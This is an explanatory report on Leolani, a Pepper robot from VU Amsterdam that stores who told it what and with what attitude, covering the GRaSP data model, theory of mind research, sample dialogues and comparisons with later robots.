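# Leolani, Piek Vossen's robot with a theory of mind for social communication

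## What the 2018 paper set out to build

Leolani is a conversational robot that stores what people tell it together with who said it. Piek Vossen, Selene Baez, Lenka Bajčetić and Bram Kraaijeveld of VU University Amsterdam wrote its software for Pepper, SoftBank's humanoid robot, and presented it in 2018. If two people tell the robot incompatible things, it keeps both statements and can bring up the disagreement in conversation. The name is Hawaiian for "voice of an angel". *Leolani* (2018) describes the design, the software parts and four sample dialogues, but reports no experiment.

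Vossen presented the work as a keynote at the 21st International Conference on Text, Speech and Dialogue in Brno, Czech Republic, in September 2018 (TSD, 2018). The eleven-page paper reads more like a research programme than a report of results. The university funded the work together with the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research, whose share came from the Spinoza prize that Vossen won in 2013. According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable (2013), the prize is the country's highest scientific distinction and gave each winner 2.5 million euros for research.

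### From newspapers to conversation

Vossen is a linguist and professor of computational lexicology. Much of his earlier work was on wordnets, which are databases that group words by meaning and link the groups. A program can use a wordnet to look up that a rabbit is a kind of animal, but not whether there is a rabbit in the room or who claims to have seen one.

Sources became central with NewsReader, a European project that Vossen coordinated from 2013 to 2016. It aimed to build a "history recorder", a program that works out from daily news in four languages what happened, where, when and to whom, and which sources contradict each other. In the project's own example, the press wrote for about two years of a coming Porsche takeover of Volkswagen. It never took place, and in 2009 Volkswagen moved to take over Porsche instead. A program that only counted reports could easily conclude that Porsche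 had taken over Volkswagen. The NewsReader team separated each event from its many mentions in print, and linked each mention to the article it came from. GRaSP (Grounded Representation and Source Perspective), the data model behind Leolani's memory, grew out of that project. *GRaSP* (Fokkens, Vossen and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that people and organisations choose what to include when they provide information.

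The Spinoza money went into a wider programme on language understanding. CLTL, the Computational Lexicology and Terminology Lab that Vossen heads, set up the programme as an alternative to approaches that treat language as a closed world of relations between words. In CLTL's view, words are highly ambiguous, but people don't notice because the social situation settles what they mean. A robot with a camera, a microphone and a memory for earlier conversations is one way to give software such a situation. The newspaper problem also recurs here, since people in a room disagree much as newspapers do.

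### People and machines both err

Vossen and his co-authors start from the premise that no machine or informant is perfect. Their example is a robot that finds an injured child. The child's account of what happened may not agree with the robot's own camera image, so the robot has to decide which to trust. The authors add that this decision depends on how serious the injury is, how much the child knows and how urgent the situation is, and that the conversation should go differently with a doctor. The example motivates the design but goes well beyond what the 2018 robot could do. The authors describe no rule for ranking a doctor's account above a child's, and their sample dialogues are about countries of origin, films and animals.

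In a 2018 interview with Computable, Vossen gave a more domestic example. The robot's object recognition may mistake somebody's coffee mug for a mobile phone. A person then has to correct the robot and can add whose mug it is, and the robot should remember both facts the next time they meet. Vossen said that speech recognition will never be perfect and that people mishear each other too. People also give wrong information, sometimes on purpose. The robot therefore needs a model that factors trust into its decisions.

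This sets the project apart from the dialogue systems that Vossen and colleagues review, which they argue rest on the assumption that signals are correct and trustworthy, even if ambiguous. They accept the recognisers for speech, faces and objects as they are, errors included, and borrow an idea from psychology to work out what a robot should do with output that may be wrong, incomplete or contradictory.

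### Theory of mind

A theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and perceptions to others, and to understand that these may be false or differ from one's own. The phrase comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them can help predict behaviour. In their first test, they showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. They froze each tape before the end and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah had recognised what the man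 wanted, but conceded that the test alone could not rule out that she had merely completed a familiar sequence of actions.

Sarah's test was mostly about purposes, but for Leolani the important part of theory of mind concerns beliefs, above all those that conflict with what one takes to be true. Here the authors draw on the psychologist Alan Leslie. Children begin to pretend in their second year, when they are only starting to build up knowledge of the world, and Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, asked why pretending does not corrupt that knowledge. In an example from Leslie (1994), a two-year-old watches a mother talk into a banana as if it were a telephone. The child represents the mother as pretending that the banana is a telephone. Because the odd content stays attached to a person and that person's attitude, it does not change what the child knows about bananas. Leslie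 called this a metarepresentation and proposed an inborn mechanism that computes it. The format (a person, an attitude, a content) is close to what Leolani's database holds for each statement it hears.

Brian Scassellati, then at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Lab, had brought these theories into robotics nearly two decades earlier. His *Theory of Mind for a Humanoid Robot* compared Leslie's account with that of the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, who divides the ability into four modules. The first detects goals in things that move by themselves, and the second detects eyes and where they point. The third, for shared attention, combines the two so that an infant can register that someone else is looking at the same object. The fourth, for beliefs, matures at around four years of age and handles thoughts of the form "John believes it is raining", whether or not it is raining.

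Scassellati worked from the bottom of this list upwards. His robot Cog had a head, a torso and two arms, with four cameras for eyes. The first systems found faces and eyes, and focused on telling animate from inanimate motion and identifying the direction of gaze. In the MIT thesis that followed, Scassellati described a fuller design in which the robot chose what to look at based partly on where people were directing their attention. The Amsterdam group worked on the top module, the one for beliefs.

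### What the authors claim to add

Vossen and colleagues credit Scassellati as the first to argue that humanoid robots should have this kind of awareness. They note that his work left out communication in language and a store in which the results of seeing and talking could accumulate. Leolani adds both by talking with people and keeping what it hears and sees in a lasting memory that can hold conflicts, uncertainty, errors and gaps. The team writes that, to the best of its knowledge, it is the first to extend Scassellati's work with further components for "an explicit model of the theory of mind for robots".

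The claim to be first is narrower than it may sound, and Vossen and his colleagues cite some similar earlier work. In 2011, Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton described a robot that runs simulations to estimate why a human teammate is behaving unexpectedly, and adapts its response. Vossen's group distinguishes Leolani from that robot because the earlier one did not represent and preserve conflicting states. The distinction is fair, but by Premack and Woodruff's standard the 2011 robot did more in one respect, because it inferred a hidden cause from behaviour, while Leolani mostly records attitudes that people have put into words. The claim to be first looks reasonable if it is read as a claim about Leolani's memory.

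### Triples and the brain

Leolani's memory consists of triples, which are statements made up of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Lenka, is from, Serbia". The triples are in RDF, a standard format for publishing data on the web, and are kept in a database called a triple store. The authors call Leolani's triple store its brain, and this report uses the same word without implying anything biological.

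The software queries the brain in SPARQL, the usual query language for RDF, by sending it a triple with one part left open. One sample dialogue shows how such simple queries can produce a conversation. The software recognises Lenka's face on the robot's camera, sends the query "Lenka, is from, ?" and gets an empty list. The robot asks Lenka where she is from, and she answers that she is from Serbia. The software stores the new triple and then sends the query "?, is from, Serbia". The only result is Lenka, so the robot says that it did not know anybody from Serbia yet.

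An empty list thus marks a gap, and a single result can serve as an answer. Multiple results need more care, because two names in reply to "who is from Serbia?" are compatible, whereas two countries of origin for one person look like a conflict. The authors attach a different response to each of these cases.

The 2018 brain uses a home-made vocabulary, which the authors named "Nice to meet You", that covers the basics of getting acquainted, such as names, places of origin, occupations and interests. For general facts, the software can consult outside services, including DBpedia (structured data drawn from Wikipedia), the place-name database GeoNames and the question-answering service Wolfram Alpha. The cameras detect objects constantly, but an object enters the memory only when a person refers to it in conversation. The brain can retrieve stored triples but cannot draw new conclusions from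 them; the authors left this to future work. The robot can therefore report what Lenka has said, but it cannot work out what else she probably believes.

### One sentence through four layers

The authors divide the software into four layers. Lenka's reply, "I am from Serbia", passes through all of them.

The first layer, signal processing, consists almost entirely of ready-made software. WebRTC, an open-source toolkit for live audio and video, detects speech, and Google's speech recognition service turns it into text. OpenFace, a face recognition library from Carnegie Mellon University, matches the face in front of the camera to Lenka. Inception, an image recognition network, labels objects in view, but those labels aren't used for this sentence. The layer outputs a string of words and the speaker's identity.

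The conversation flow layer is the controller. It prompted the question about Lenka's origin by matching the empty query result against the robot's standing goal of getting social information, and it determines how to interpret the answer.

Next, the natural language layer splits the text into words and decides whether it is a question or a statement, because the two go to different parsing routines. A rule-based parser that the group wrote then assigns the roles of subject, predicate and object. At this point "I" has to become Lenka, which is possible only because the camera has already identified the speaker. The same layer checks the wording for negation, certainty and emotion. The rules had to be quick because a person is waiting for a reply. The authors state that their basic grammar handles "a large portion of common language" but give no figures.

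Finally, the knowledge representation layer stores the triple in the brain, along with its source, Lenka, and her attitude, and runs the follow-up query. The natural language layer then uses another set of rules to turn the resulting triples into English, and Pepper speaks the sentence.

An error at one step in this chain carries into the next. If OpenFace mistakes Selene for Lenka, the brain will store a well-formed triple that names the wrong woman. The design includes at least one check. When the software has low confidence in a name it has just heard, the robot repeats the name and asks for confirmation. Storing the source of every statement does not prevent such errors, but it leaves a record that someone could use to find them later.

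### The phrase "reference machine"

The paper's full title calls Leolani "a reference machine with a theory of mind for social communication". The authors never define "reference machine", but they come closest in the abstract, where they write that the robot can refer to the world, to its knowledge about the world, and to the encounters with people that yielded this knowledge. In Vossen's biography for the Brno conference, TSD more directly describes the Reference Machine as the project the whole group was then working on, software meant to make sense of what happens in the world both by reading the news and by talking with people. Leolani would then be the conversational half of a larger plan, and NewsReader's successors the news-reading half.

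"Reference" in "reference machine" has its linguistic sense, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. Vossen told Computable that the three themes of the research were identity, reference and perspective, and illustrated the difficulty with the name Ronaldo. Software trained on word statistics will link the name to the famous footballer. Someone chatting about a friend called Ronaldo doesn't think of the footballer, but the systems of the time could not pick out the friend. To get this right, a robot needs a record of the particular people around it and of what they have talked about before. To refer back to earlier conversations, it also needs a record of the conversations themselves, which a bare triple such as "Lenka, is from, Serbia" cannot hold.

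## Recording who said what: the example of Bram laughing

GRaSP records who said what by storing the content of a statement separately from each occasion when someone made it. Vossen and colleagues illustrate this with a disagreement about whether Bram is laughing.

Lenka speaks first and tells the robot, "Bram is laughing". The software creates an entry for a laughing event and adds a claim, identified as claim1, whose content is the triple "laugh, has actor, Bram". It also records a mention of the claim, which points to characters 0 to 16 of Lenka's first turn (the whole sentence). Lenka is the source of this mention. Her perspective has three values: she confirms the claim, is uncertain about it and is surprised.

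Selene then says, "No, Bram is not laughing". The software derives claim1 again instead of creating an opposite claim, and adds only a new mention, with Selene as its source and a perspective in which she denies the claim and is certain. Finally Lenka changes her mind and says, "Yes, you are right". The brain stores another mention of claim1, in which Lenka denies it and is certain, and keeps her first perspective.

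| Claim | Mention | Source | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim1 | "Bram is laughing" (chat 1, turn 1) | Lenka | confirms, uncertain, surprised |
| claim1 | "No, Bram is not laughing" (chat 2, turn 1) | Selene | denies, certain |
| claim1 | "Yes, you are right" (chat 1, turn 2) | Lenka | denies, certain |

The brain holds claim1 only once, and all three mentions point to it. There are two sources and three perspectives, two of them Lenka's.

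The example illustrates the data format, but the software of 2018 would probably have struggled to produce it. The software took the values for uncertainty and surprise from the text alone, and nothing in the words "Bram is laughing" signals either. The authors mention detectors for tone of voice and facial expression only as things the model could accommodate. Lenka's "Yes, you are right" would be even harder to interpret. It mentions neither Bram nor laughing, and the "yes" counts as a denial because Lenka is agreeing with Selene's "no". A program would have to work out that "you" means Selene and then find what Selene said in another chat. The authors give the correct result but don't explain how a program would reach it.

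### How GRaSP keeps the parts separate

Fokkens and colleagues built GRaSP in three layers. The instance layer holds people, things and events in what they call "some (presumed) world". The mention layer holds the physical traces that refer to them, such as a stretch of text, a sound or part of an image. The attribution layer holds each source's stance, which is the perspective in the table above. By the end of the example both women deny that Bram is laughing, but the laughing event keeps its entry because the world in the instance layer is only presumed and their denials have to refer to something.

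Claims get identifiers for a similar reason. Once the triple "laugh, has actor, Bram" is named claim1, other triples can refer to it and record who mentioned it and with what attitude. A plain RDF triple also cannot express "not", so GRaSP records Selene's "not" as part of her perspective. The content of her statement then stays identical to Lenka's, and the software can match the two by their identifier.

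A database that stored only whether Bram is laughing would lose nearly all of this, and its entry would depend on who spoke last. Lenka's first statement would set the entry to true, Selene's would change it to false, and Lenka's second would leave it false. The database would have no record that the two women had disagreed, or that Lenka had been unsure and then changed her mind.

The matching is easy here because Selene denies exactly what Lenka said. If Selene had said "Bram is crying" instead, the software would have stored a different claim, and the 2018 model has no rule that a person who is crying is not laughing. Fokkens and colleagues met a similar difficulty in their example about measles vaccines, which includes an estimate that vaccination prevented 17.1 million deaths between 2000 and 2014 and a report of 108 deaths resulting from vaccines. They enter the estimate as a denial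 that vaccination causes death, but concede that this is a simplification. Someone can consistently believe that vaccines prevent many deaths and occasionally cause one.

### A camera signal as one more mention

GRaSP treats sensor data like speech. If the robot recognises Bram's face, the software adds an entry called FaceRecognition1 to the list of Bram's mentions, next to the three utterances. This entry is a mention of Bram but not of claim1, because it records only that he was in view, not whether he was laughing.

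To help settle the question, the robot would have to read Bram's expression. Vossen and colleagues write that a facial expression detector "could" do this, and they give "sad" as a possible value. They don't report having done so, and the vision software they list handles eye contact, faces and objects but not expressions. "Sad" also fits the format awkwardly, because the field is meant for the source's attitude to the claim, such as Lenka's surprise. Here the source is a camera, and "sad" would be Bram's emotion. Anyone building the detector would need to record the emotions of people it sees separately from the attitudes of sources, because otherwise a search for sad sources would return the camera.

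### What a query can find

Once the mentions are recorded, simple queries give useful answers. A search for sources that deny claim1 returns Selene and Lenka. To find who changed their mind, the software can search for sources that confirm a claim in one mention and deny it in another, which returns only Lenka. Other queries could list every utterance that refers to Bram, or every claim about which somebody was uncertain. Fokkens and colleagues were thinking of social scientists who would ask such questions, and who might also want to check whether a source's predictions came true.

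*A communicative robot to learn about us and the world* (Vossen, Baez Santamaria and colleagues, 2019) adds more queries, such as who makes claims about other people that those people deny. That query would suit this example, because Bram is the obvious person to ask about his own laughter, but nobody asks him.

The order of events is less clear. All three turns are dated 12 May 2018, with no time of day. The turn numbers in chat 1 show that Lenka first confirmed the claim and later denied it. Selene's denial is in chat 2, so neither the dates nor the turn numbers show whether it came before or after Lenka's change of mind. Only the words "you are right" suggest that Lenka was responding to her. More exact timestamps would settle the order, and the format allows them, but the worked example in the 2019 paper again gives only a date.

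The model also leaves open who is right. Here any simple method would favour Selene, since the denials outnumber the confirmation and are more certain. But counting all mentions can easily give a different result from counting only each person's latest view, and the authors give no rule for choosing between these methods. In 2019 Vossen and colleagues wrote that the robot only reports conflicts, and that it might eventually form its own judgment from the evidence. They also wrote that, given a theory of mind, conflicting information "does not pose an issue". That is true for storing the claims, but a robot that had to act differently depending on whether Bram was laughing would still need to decide which claim to accept.

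### Stated and unstated beliefs

Whether such a record amounts to a theory of mind depends largely on which part of the definition one stresses. Vossen and colleagues stress the awareness that other people may be wrong or see things differently, and the laughing example fits this fairly well. The brain can store Lenka's and Selene's views of the same claim without marking either as true, and it can keep a view that Lenka has given up. But the definition also covers goals and perceptions, and the published model has no entries for other people's goals or for what Lenka can see from where she is standing.

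Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, define theory of mind as making sense of observable behaviour by reasoning about unobservable mental states. In the laughing example, Lenka and Selene state their beliefs, so the software has little to infer beyond the meaning of their sentences.

The usual test of such inference is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In a common version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. A child who has watched this is asked where Sally believes the marble is. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move.

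Leolani's brain could produce this answer by luck. Suppose Sally tells the robot before leaving that the marble is in the basket, and Anne later tells it that the marble is in the box. A query for Sally's view returns the basket, which is correct. But if Sally stays and silently watches Anne move the marble, the query still returns the basket, which is now wrong. If Sally never mentions the marble, the query returns nothing. The published model has no rule for inferring that people learn from what happens in front of them and miss what happens while they are away.

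Some of the information such a rule would need exists. The software recognises faces, the sample dialogues mark people leaving and arriving, and the 2019 version also records who was present in each situation. In that version, the robot can even guess at attitudes that nobody has stated. If Karla likes Scrappy-Doo and Scrappy-Doo is a dog, the robot can infer that Karla likes dogs, and may then ask whether she likes Felix the cat as well. But it bases this guess on the kinds of things Karla likes, not on what she has seen or missed.

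The paper also doesn't work through a belief about a belief, such as Lenka thinking that Selene thinks that Bram is laughing. In its example, each woman states only her own view. GRaSP comes close to allowing beliefs about beliefs, since Fokkens and colleagues distinguish the publisher of a text from a person quoted in it. This distinction might make it possible to store Lenka's report of Selene's opinion.

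### A robot that passes false-belief tasks

Two years after the Leolani paper, *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) described a system built for this kind of inference. The system also used a Pepper robot, with two extra depth cameras on tripods. Two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes with lids, and were free to move the cubes or leave the room.

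Dynamic epistemic logic represents beliefs with possible worlds, which are descriptions of how things might be. A person believes a statement if it is true in every world that the person considers possible. In the logic's notation, B<sub>A</sub> In(red cube, box 1) means "A believes that the red cube is in box 1". Whenever somebody acts, the software makes two copies of the current worlds. It applies the change to one copy, for everybody who saw the action, and leaves the other as it was, for everybody who missed it. The robot assumes that people in the room see everything that happens there.

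In the robot's version of the Sally-Anne task, A puts the red cube in box 1 while B watches. A leaves, and B moves the cube to box 2. In the actual world the cube is now in box 2, but the only world A considers possible is still one in which it is in box 1. If somebody asks where A believes the cube is, the software looks it up in that world, and the robot answers "box 1" without anyone having told it what A believes.

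Because the belief operator can be repeated, the same method covers beliefs about beliefs. In a task with three people, A leaves, B moves the cube from box 1 to box 2 and leaves too, and C moves it back. A then returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again. A and B are now both right that the cube is in box 2, but each wrongly believes that the other thinks it is in box 1. The robot also answered correctly here, although the researchers had not programmed it for this task. To their knowledge, it was the first robot to pass a false-belief task of this higher order.

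Fifty people who did not know the robot took part in 25 experiments on the simpler task, and the robot identified the false belief correctly in all of them. In most experiments, however, participants had to repeat at least one action that the cameras had missed, usually because the cube moved too fast. The perfect score is therefore good evidence for the reasoning but little evidence of how the robot would do without someone to correct its perception. *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (2026) applies the same logic to mobile robots, each of which tracks which teammates it believes have discovered a task.

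The limits of Dissing and Bolander's robot are nearly the opposite of Leolani's. It assumes that its own picture of the world is complete and correct, and its logic cannot model people announcing facts or recovering from false beliefs. Lenka's "Yes, you are right" is both a reaction to what someone said and a change of mind, so that robot could not represent the laughing example.

### Placing the two robots

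*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A machine must learn to map an agent and its surroundings to a model of that agent, and the model must then map a situation to "insights" about the agent, such as an intention, an emotion or a likely decision. Neither robot fully meets this definition, because neither learns its models of people from experience.

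Dissing and Bolander's robot has something like the second step, since it takes in a scene and returns beliefs, but it uses the same rule for everybody, and its designers wrote that rule by hand. A query to Leolani's brain mostly returns what a person has already said. Leolani does better on another of Cuzzolin's requirements, that the machine seek new evidence when something is ambiguous. Cuzzolin also observes that people seldom communicate their mental states directly, which is a problem for a robot that depends on people telling it about them.

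Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, offer an account closer to GRaSP's concerns. They treat inferring a person's beliefs as a problem of provenance, which involves what the person has encountered, in what order, from whom, and how credible it was. In their example, Sam sees a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam will believe that the bag contains chocolate, unless a trusted friend has already said that the label is wrong and the bag contains popcorn, in which case Sam will believe the friend.

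Leolani's brain also records provenance, but only for the robot's own information. It shows that the robot heard a claim from Lenka, but not where Lenka got it. Dissing and Bolander's robot tracks what each person has seen and ignores what people tell one another. A robot would need both kinds of record to deal with Sam and the friend.

Gurney and Marsella also distinguish a false belief from an absent one, where a person has never come across the information. When Leolani's brain has no claim from Lenka on a subject, Lenka may also have a view she hasn't mentioned. The distinction between false and absent beliefs matters in a later scenario from Vossen's group, in *EMISSOR* (Báez Santamaría, Baier and colleagues, 2021). A man called Carl tells Leolani that he can't find his pillbox, and the robot spots it under the table. The model represents Carl as not knowing the location while Leolani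 knows it. This is close to a false-belief task, but Carl lacks a belief rather than holding a false one, and he says so himself.

A robot may not always need to infer such things. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, argues that people often understand each other by responding and repairing misunderstandings as they go, without first working out what is in the other's mind. On this view, it is reasonable for Leolani to find out what somebody thinks by asking. Asking works less well when the person doesn't know that anything is wrong. Dissing and Bolander programmed their robot for that case. When somebody reaches for a box that they wrongly believe contains a cube, the robot tells them where the cube is now.

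## Turning gaps and conflicts into conversation: the film and rabbit dialogues

Leolani's software chooses what to say next by comparing the contents of the brain with a few standing goals. Vossen and colleagues use the belief, desire and intention model, which goes back to a 1987 book by the philosopher Michael Bratman. The robot's beliefs are whatever the software currently senses, understands and remembers, such as Lenka's face and the fact that her country of origin is missing. Its desires are the goals, which the designers fixed in advance. Vossen and colleagues describe the robot as "hungry for social knowledge", meaning that it always aims to learn people's names, professions and interests, and to clear up uncertainties and conflicts. An intention is the next action, which the software picks from a library of plans. The robot can look for somebody to talk to, meet a new person, greet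 a known one, detect objects or converse, which means asking, stating, listening or replying.

For Bratman, an intention is a lasting commitment around which people make further plans. Each of Leolani's intentions covers only the next step. The robot asks about Lenka because its brain has a gap at that moment, not because it plans to get to know her over several meetings. But its hunger for knowledge lets it start conversations itself, whereas many dialogue systems of the time waited for a person to speak first.

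In *Knowledge acquisition for dialogue agents using reinforcement learning on graph representations*, Baez Santamaria, Wang and Vossen (2024) call the standing goal, which was called a "desire" in 2018, an "intention". An intention is a target state of knowledge, such as having more claims or more perspectives, while "desire" now means a specific pattern in the brain that the robot could act on.

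The appendix to the 2018 paper illustrates the original scheme in four dialogues, with notes in brackets on what the software does. The paper presents them as examples and doesn't report how often real conversations went this smoothly.

### A new friend from Mexico

In the simplest dialogue, the robot sees a woman it doesn't recognise, introduces itself and asks her name. She says she is Selene. The software stores triples that make her a new friend (the brain's term for anyone the robot has met), and the robot repeats her name so that she can confirm it. The software then queries the brain about Selene and finds social information missing, so the robot asks where she is from. She says Mexico. The software stores the answer, searches for friends from Mexico and finds only Selene, so the robot says it now knows one person from Mexico.

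The search at the end resembles the one about Serbia in Lenka's case. It gives the robot something to say besides the next question, which makes the conversation less like filling in a form.

### Two kinds of film

After saying that she is from Serbia, Lenka asks where Bram is from, and the software finds the Netherlands in the brain. She then says that Bram likes romantic movies. The software stores this with Lenka as the source, and the robot repeats it to her. Lenka leaves, and Bram arrives and says that he likes science fiction movies. The software stores his statement too and queries the brain for what Bram likes. The query returns two values instead of the expected one. The robot says "I am surprised" and then reports both statements, attributing the one about romantic movies to Lenka and the one about science fiction to Bram.

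The attribution is correct, but there is no real conflict, because a person can like both kinds of film. The 2018 paper distinguishes "disjunctive" values, which exclude each other, from "orthogonal" values, which don't, but gives no rule for telling them apart. In the rabbit dialogue below, the robot reports without surprise that Selene says rabbits bite and Bram says they cuddle. Those two claims are at least as hard to reconcile as the two tastes in film. The robot's surprise apparently depends on how many values the software expects for a predicate, and one is a poor choice for "likes".

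Baez Santamaria and colleagues use a stricter test in the 2024 version, counting two values as a conflict only if the vocabulary marks the predicate as allowing a single value. Unless the vocabulary marked "likes" this way, Bram's tastes would count as an overlap. Their sample reply for such an overlap is "You ate french food and now moroccan food", which expresses no surprise.

The robot also fails to ask Bram the obvious next question, whether he likes romantic films as well, even though he is standing in front of it. He might volunteer this after hearing the two claims, but the dialogue ends there. The robot has also told Bram what Lenka said about him in his absence. This is harmless when the subject is films, but it may not be when the subject is somebody's health or money. The 2024 paper acknowledges that using people as sources could raise privacy concerns, particularly with vulnerable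 groups.

### "Do you believe Lenka?"

In another dialogue, Bram asks the robot what it knows. It tells him that he is from the Netherlands and that he said so himself. It also says that it knows Lenka. When Bram asks "Where is she from?", the software has to replace "she" with Lenka before it can query the brain. In Vossen and colleagues' 2019 version, the software looks for the last person mentioned and checks the gender. If its confidence is too low, the robot asks whom the speaker means. In this dialogue, the robot answers that Lenka is from Serbia and that Lenka said so.

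Bram then asks whether the robot believes Lenka. The software retrieves the perspective stored with her statement and finds no uncertainty or denial. The robot says, "I believe her."

The rule treats the absence of recorded doubt as belief, so it would not distinguish a confident liar from an honest person. It also depends on the software noticing doubt. The 2019 system made a "rough estimate" of the speaker's attitude from a small list of words such as "think", along with modal verbs and words such as "never". If Lenka had sounded hesitant without using any of these words, the brain would have no record of it.

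In *Knowledge-centered conversational agents with a drive to learn*, Báez Santamaría (2024) proposes that an agent treat information nobody has stated as unknown rather than false. By that standard, finding no doubts in a search means only that the software has recorded none, so "Nobody has told me otherwise" would be a more accurate answer than "I believe her".

Believing people by default is sensible when they say where they come from, but the rule fails when sources conflict. In the film dialogue, it would make the robot believe both Lenka and Bram, since neither sounded unsure and neither denied what the other said. That is fine for films. But if two confident speakers gave different birthplaces for Karla, the robot would have to say that it believed both, and at least one would be wrong.

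### The cat that became a rabbit

The last dialogue starts when the recogniser labels an object in front of the camera as a cat. Shortly afterwards Bram appears, and the robot tells him it has just seen a cat. Bram replies that it is a rabbit. The software changes the label on the image to "rabbit" and stores it in the brain. Bram adds that he likes this rabbit.

Bram leaves and Selene arrives. Because of Bram's correction, the robot will now label the object "rabbit" if the camera sees it again, even when the recogniser gives "cat" the higher score. The robot tells Selene that it has met a rabbit. She says that rabbits bite and she prefers cats, then asks whether the robot has ever seen a cat. The software searches for perceived objects with the label "cat" and finds none, so the robot says that it has never seen one. A wider search for perceived animals returns a rabbit and a panda. Selene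 also asks what rabbits do and who likes them, and the robot answers with what people have said, naming the speaker each time.

The robot accepts Bram's correction simply because he made it. It doesn't check how reliable he has been or ask Selene for a second opinion when she arrives soon afterwards. If Bram had been joking, the robot would still trust his label over its camera at every later sighting. The paper's introduction raises the question of whether a robot should trust an injured child's account or its own perception. In the rabbit dialogue, the robot in effect trusts the person. This is a reasonable default for telling rabbits from cats, which most people do very well, but it would be a poor rule for judging an injury.

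The robot's denial that it has ever seen a cat is odder, since it had told Bram about one shortly before. GRaSP can record a camera as a source, as well as people, as the laughing example showed. The brain could have kept both the camera's "cat" and Bram's correction, and the robot could have told Selene that it had mistaken a rabbit for a cat until Bram corrected it. Instead, the new label replaces the old one, so the brain loses the robot's disagreement with Bram, even though the design preserves disagreements between people.

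The robot also tells Selene that Bram likes rabbits, although he had said only that he liked this one. According to the 2019 paper, the brain in the first version had a single entry for each type of object, so a statement about one rabbit was probably stored in the same place as statements about rabbits in general.

### Eight types of thought

Vossen and colleagues presented a revised scheme at the Dialogue conference in Moscow in 2019. When a new triple enters the brain, the software now runs a set of queries around it. Each query looks for a particular pattern, such as a gap or a conflict, and the authors call the result a thought. A drive is a standing goal, such as filling gaps or resolving conflicts, that turns the thought into something to say. There are eight types of thought:

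| Thought | What the software has found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinality conflict | two values where only one is possible | Karla was born in France; Karla was born in Japan |
| Negation conflict | a direct denial of an earlier statement | Karla lives in Paris; Karla does not live in Paris |
| Subject gap | a missing fact about the subject | the brain has no home city for Karla |
| Object gap | a missing fact about the object | Karla likes Scrappy-Doo, but the brain has no entry for what that is |
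| Overlap | a new statement that shares a part with an old one | Karla lives in Paris, and so does Tom |
| Statement novelty | whether the robot has heard the statement before, and from whom | Karla says that she lived in Paris, which Tom had already said |
| Entity novelty | a person, place or thing that is new to the brain | Karla visited Morocco, which nobody had mentioned before |
| Trust | a score for the speaker | see below |

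Subject gaps come from the designers' vocabulary, which specifies that a person lives in a city and has a favourite interest. Karla is a person, so if the brain has no city for her, the robot can ask where she lives. Conflicts and overlaps depend on what people have already told the robot. Because Karla and Tom both live in Paris, the robot asks Karla whether she knows its friend Tom.

The robot can fill an object gap by asking people or consulting the web. For example, someone may say that Scrappy-Doo is a dog, and DBpedia can add that dogs are mammals. But the software stores the object under whatever text the speech recogniser produces. If the recogniser mishears "Scrappy-Doo", the brain gains an entry for something that doesn't exist, and the robot may well ask what it is.

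The definition of a cardinality conflict avoids the mistake in the film dialogue. It covers only predicates that are "strictly one-to-one". That wording is slightly loose, since many people are born in France, and the definition only needs each person to have one birthplace. Homes are harder to handle because people move. If Karla lived in Paris when Tom mentioned it but has since left, Tom's statement and a later denial are both correct. The 2019 paper describes a plan to record whether a statement is about the past, the present or the future, which would help.

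### Questions without end

The 2019 paper concedes that gaps and novelty could keep the robot asking questions forever. The robot lacks the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of relevance and quantity, by which speakers should keep to the point and give as much information as the conversation needs but no more. As a stopgap, the software picks at random when there are too many possible responses. It also favours recent information and facts connected to the person it is talking to. These rules reduce the number of questions but don't measure whether a question is worth asking.

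Báez Santamaría, Vossen and Baier (2022), in *Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs*, give an example of how one answer leads to the next question. A person says "I like reading", and the robot asks whether reading is something people do. When told that people read books, it asks what else they read, as a child might. Their transcript of a conversation with a student is much stranger. When the student says they like chatting, the robot asks, "What types of Instance like chatting do person or Instance usually like". When the student asks what it wants to know, it replies that "agent usually want to verb.cognition" but that it doesn't know about this case.

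"Instance" and "verb.cognition" are category labels from the software that ended up in the English sentences. Better wording would remove them, but the questions would still have little point, because the software asks whenever it finds a slot in the vocabulary with no value. The group later tried to have the software learn which thoughts to act on.

### Trust without a record of accuracy

The trust score depends on how much a person has talked with the robot, how much the robot has learned from them, and how many conflicts they have caused. The formula is unpublished, but presumably talk and learning raise the score and conflicts lower it.

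None of the three shows whether the person was right. Somebody who talks a lot and is often wrong could score well if nobody contradicts them. Conflicts could also count against the wrong person. Suppose Tom tells the robot that Karla was born in France, and Karla then says that she was born in Japan. If the software counts the conflict against whoever speaks second, Karla loses trust for correcting a mistake about her own life. The paper doesn't specify which speaker the conflict counts against. The robot did not yet use trust to decide how to respond to conflicts, which the paper leaves for a future version.

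A robot that can check what people tell it can learn whom to trust from their accuracy. Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019), in *Would a robot trust you?*, based such a robot on an experiment in which adults advised preschool children on which of two boxes hid a sticker. Helpers pointed to the correct box, and trickers pointed to the wrong one. Only the five-year-olds could distinguish helpers from trickers. The robot stores where the sticker was and what the adviser suggested, and uses these episodes to build a separate probability model for each person, which predicts whether that person's next piece of advice will be right. When the robot meets a stranger, it forms a first impression from its experience with other people, giving extra weight to surprising episodes such as betrayals. The system reproduced the children's results.

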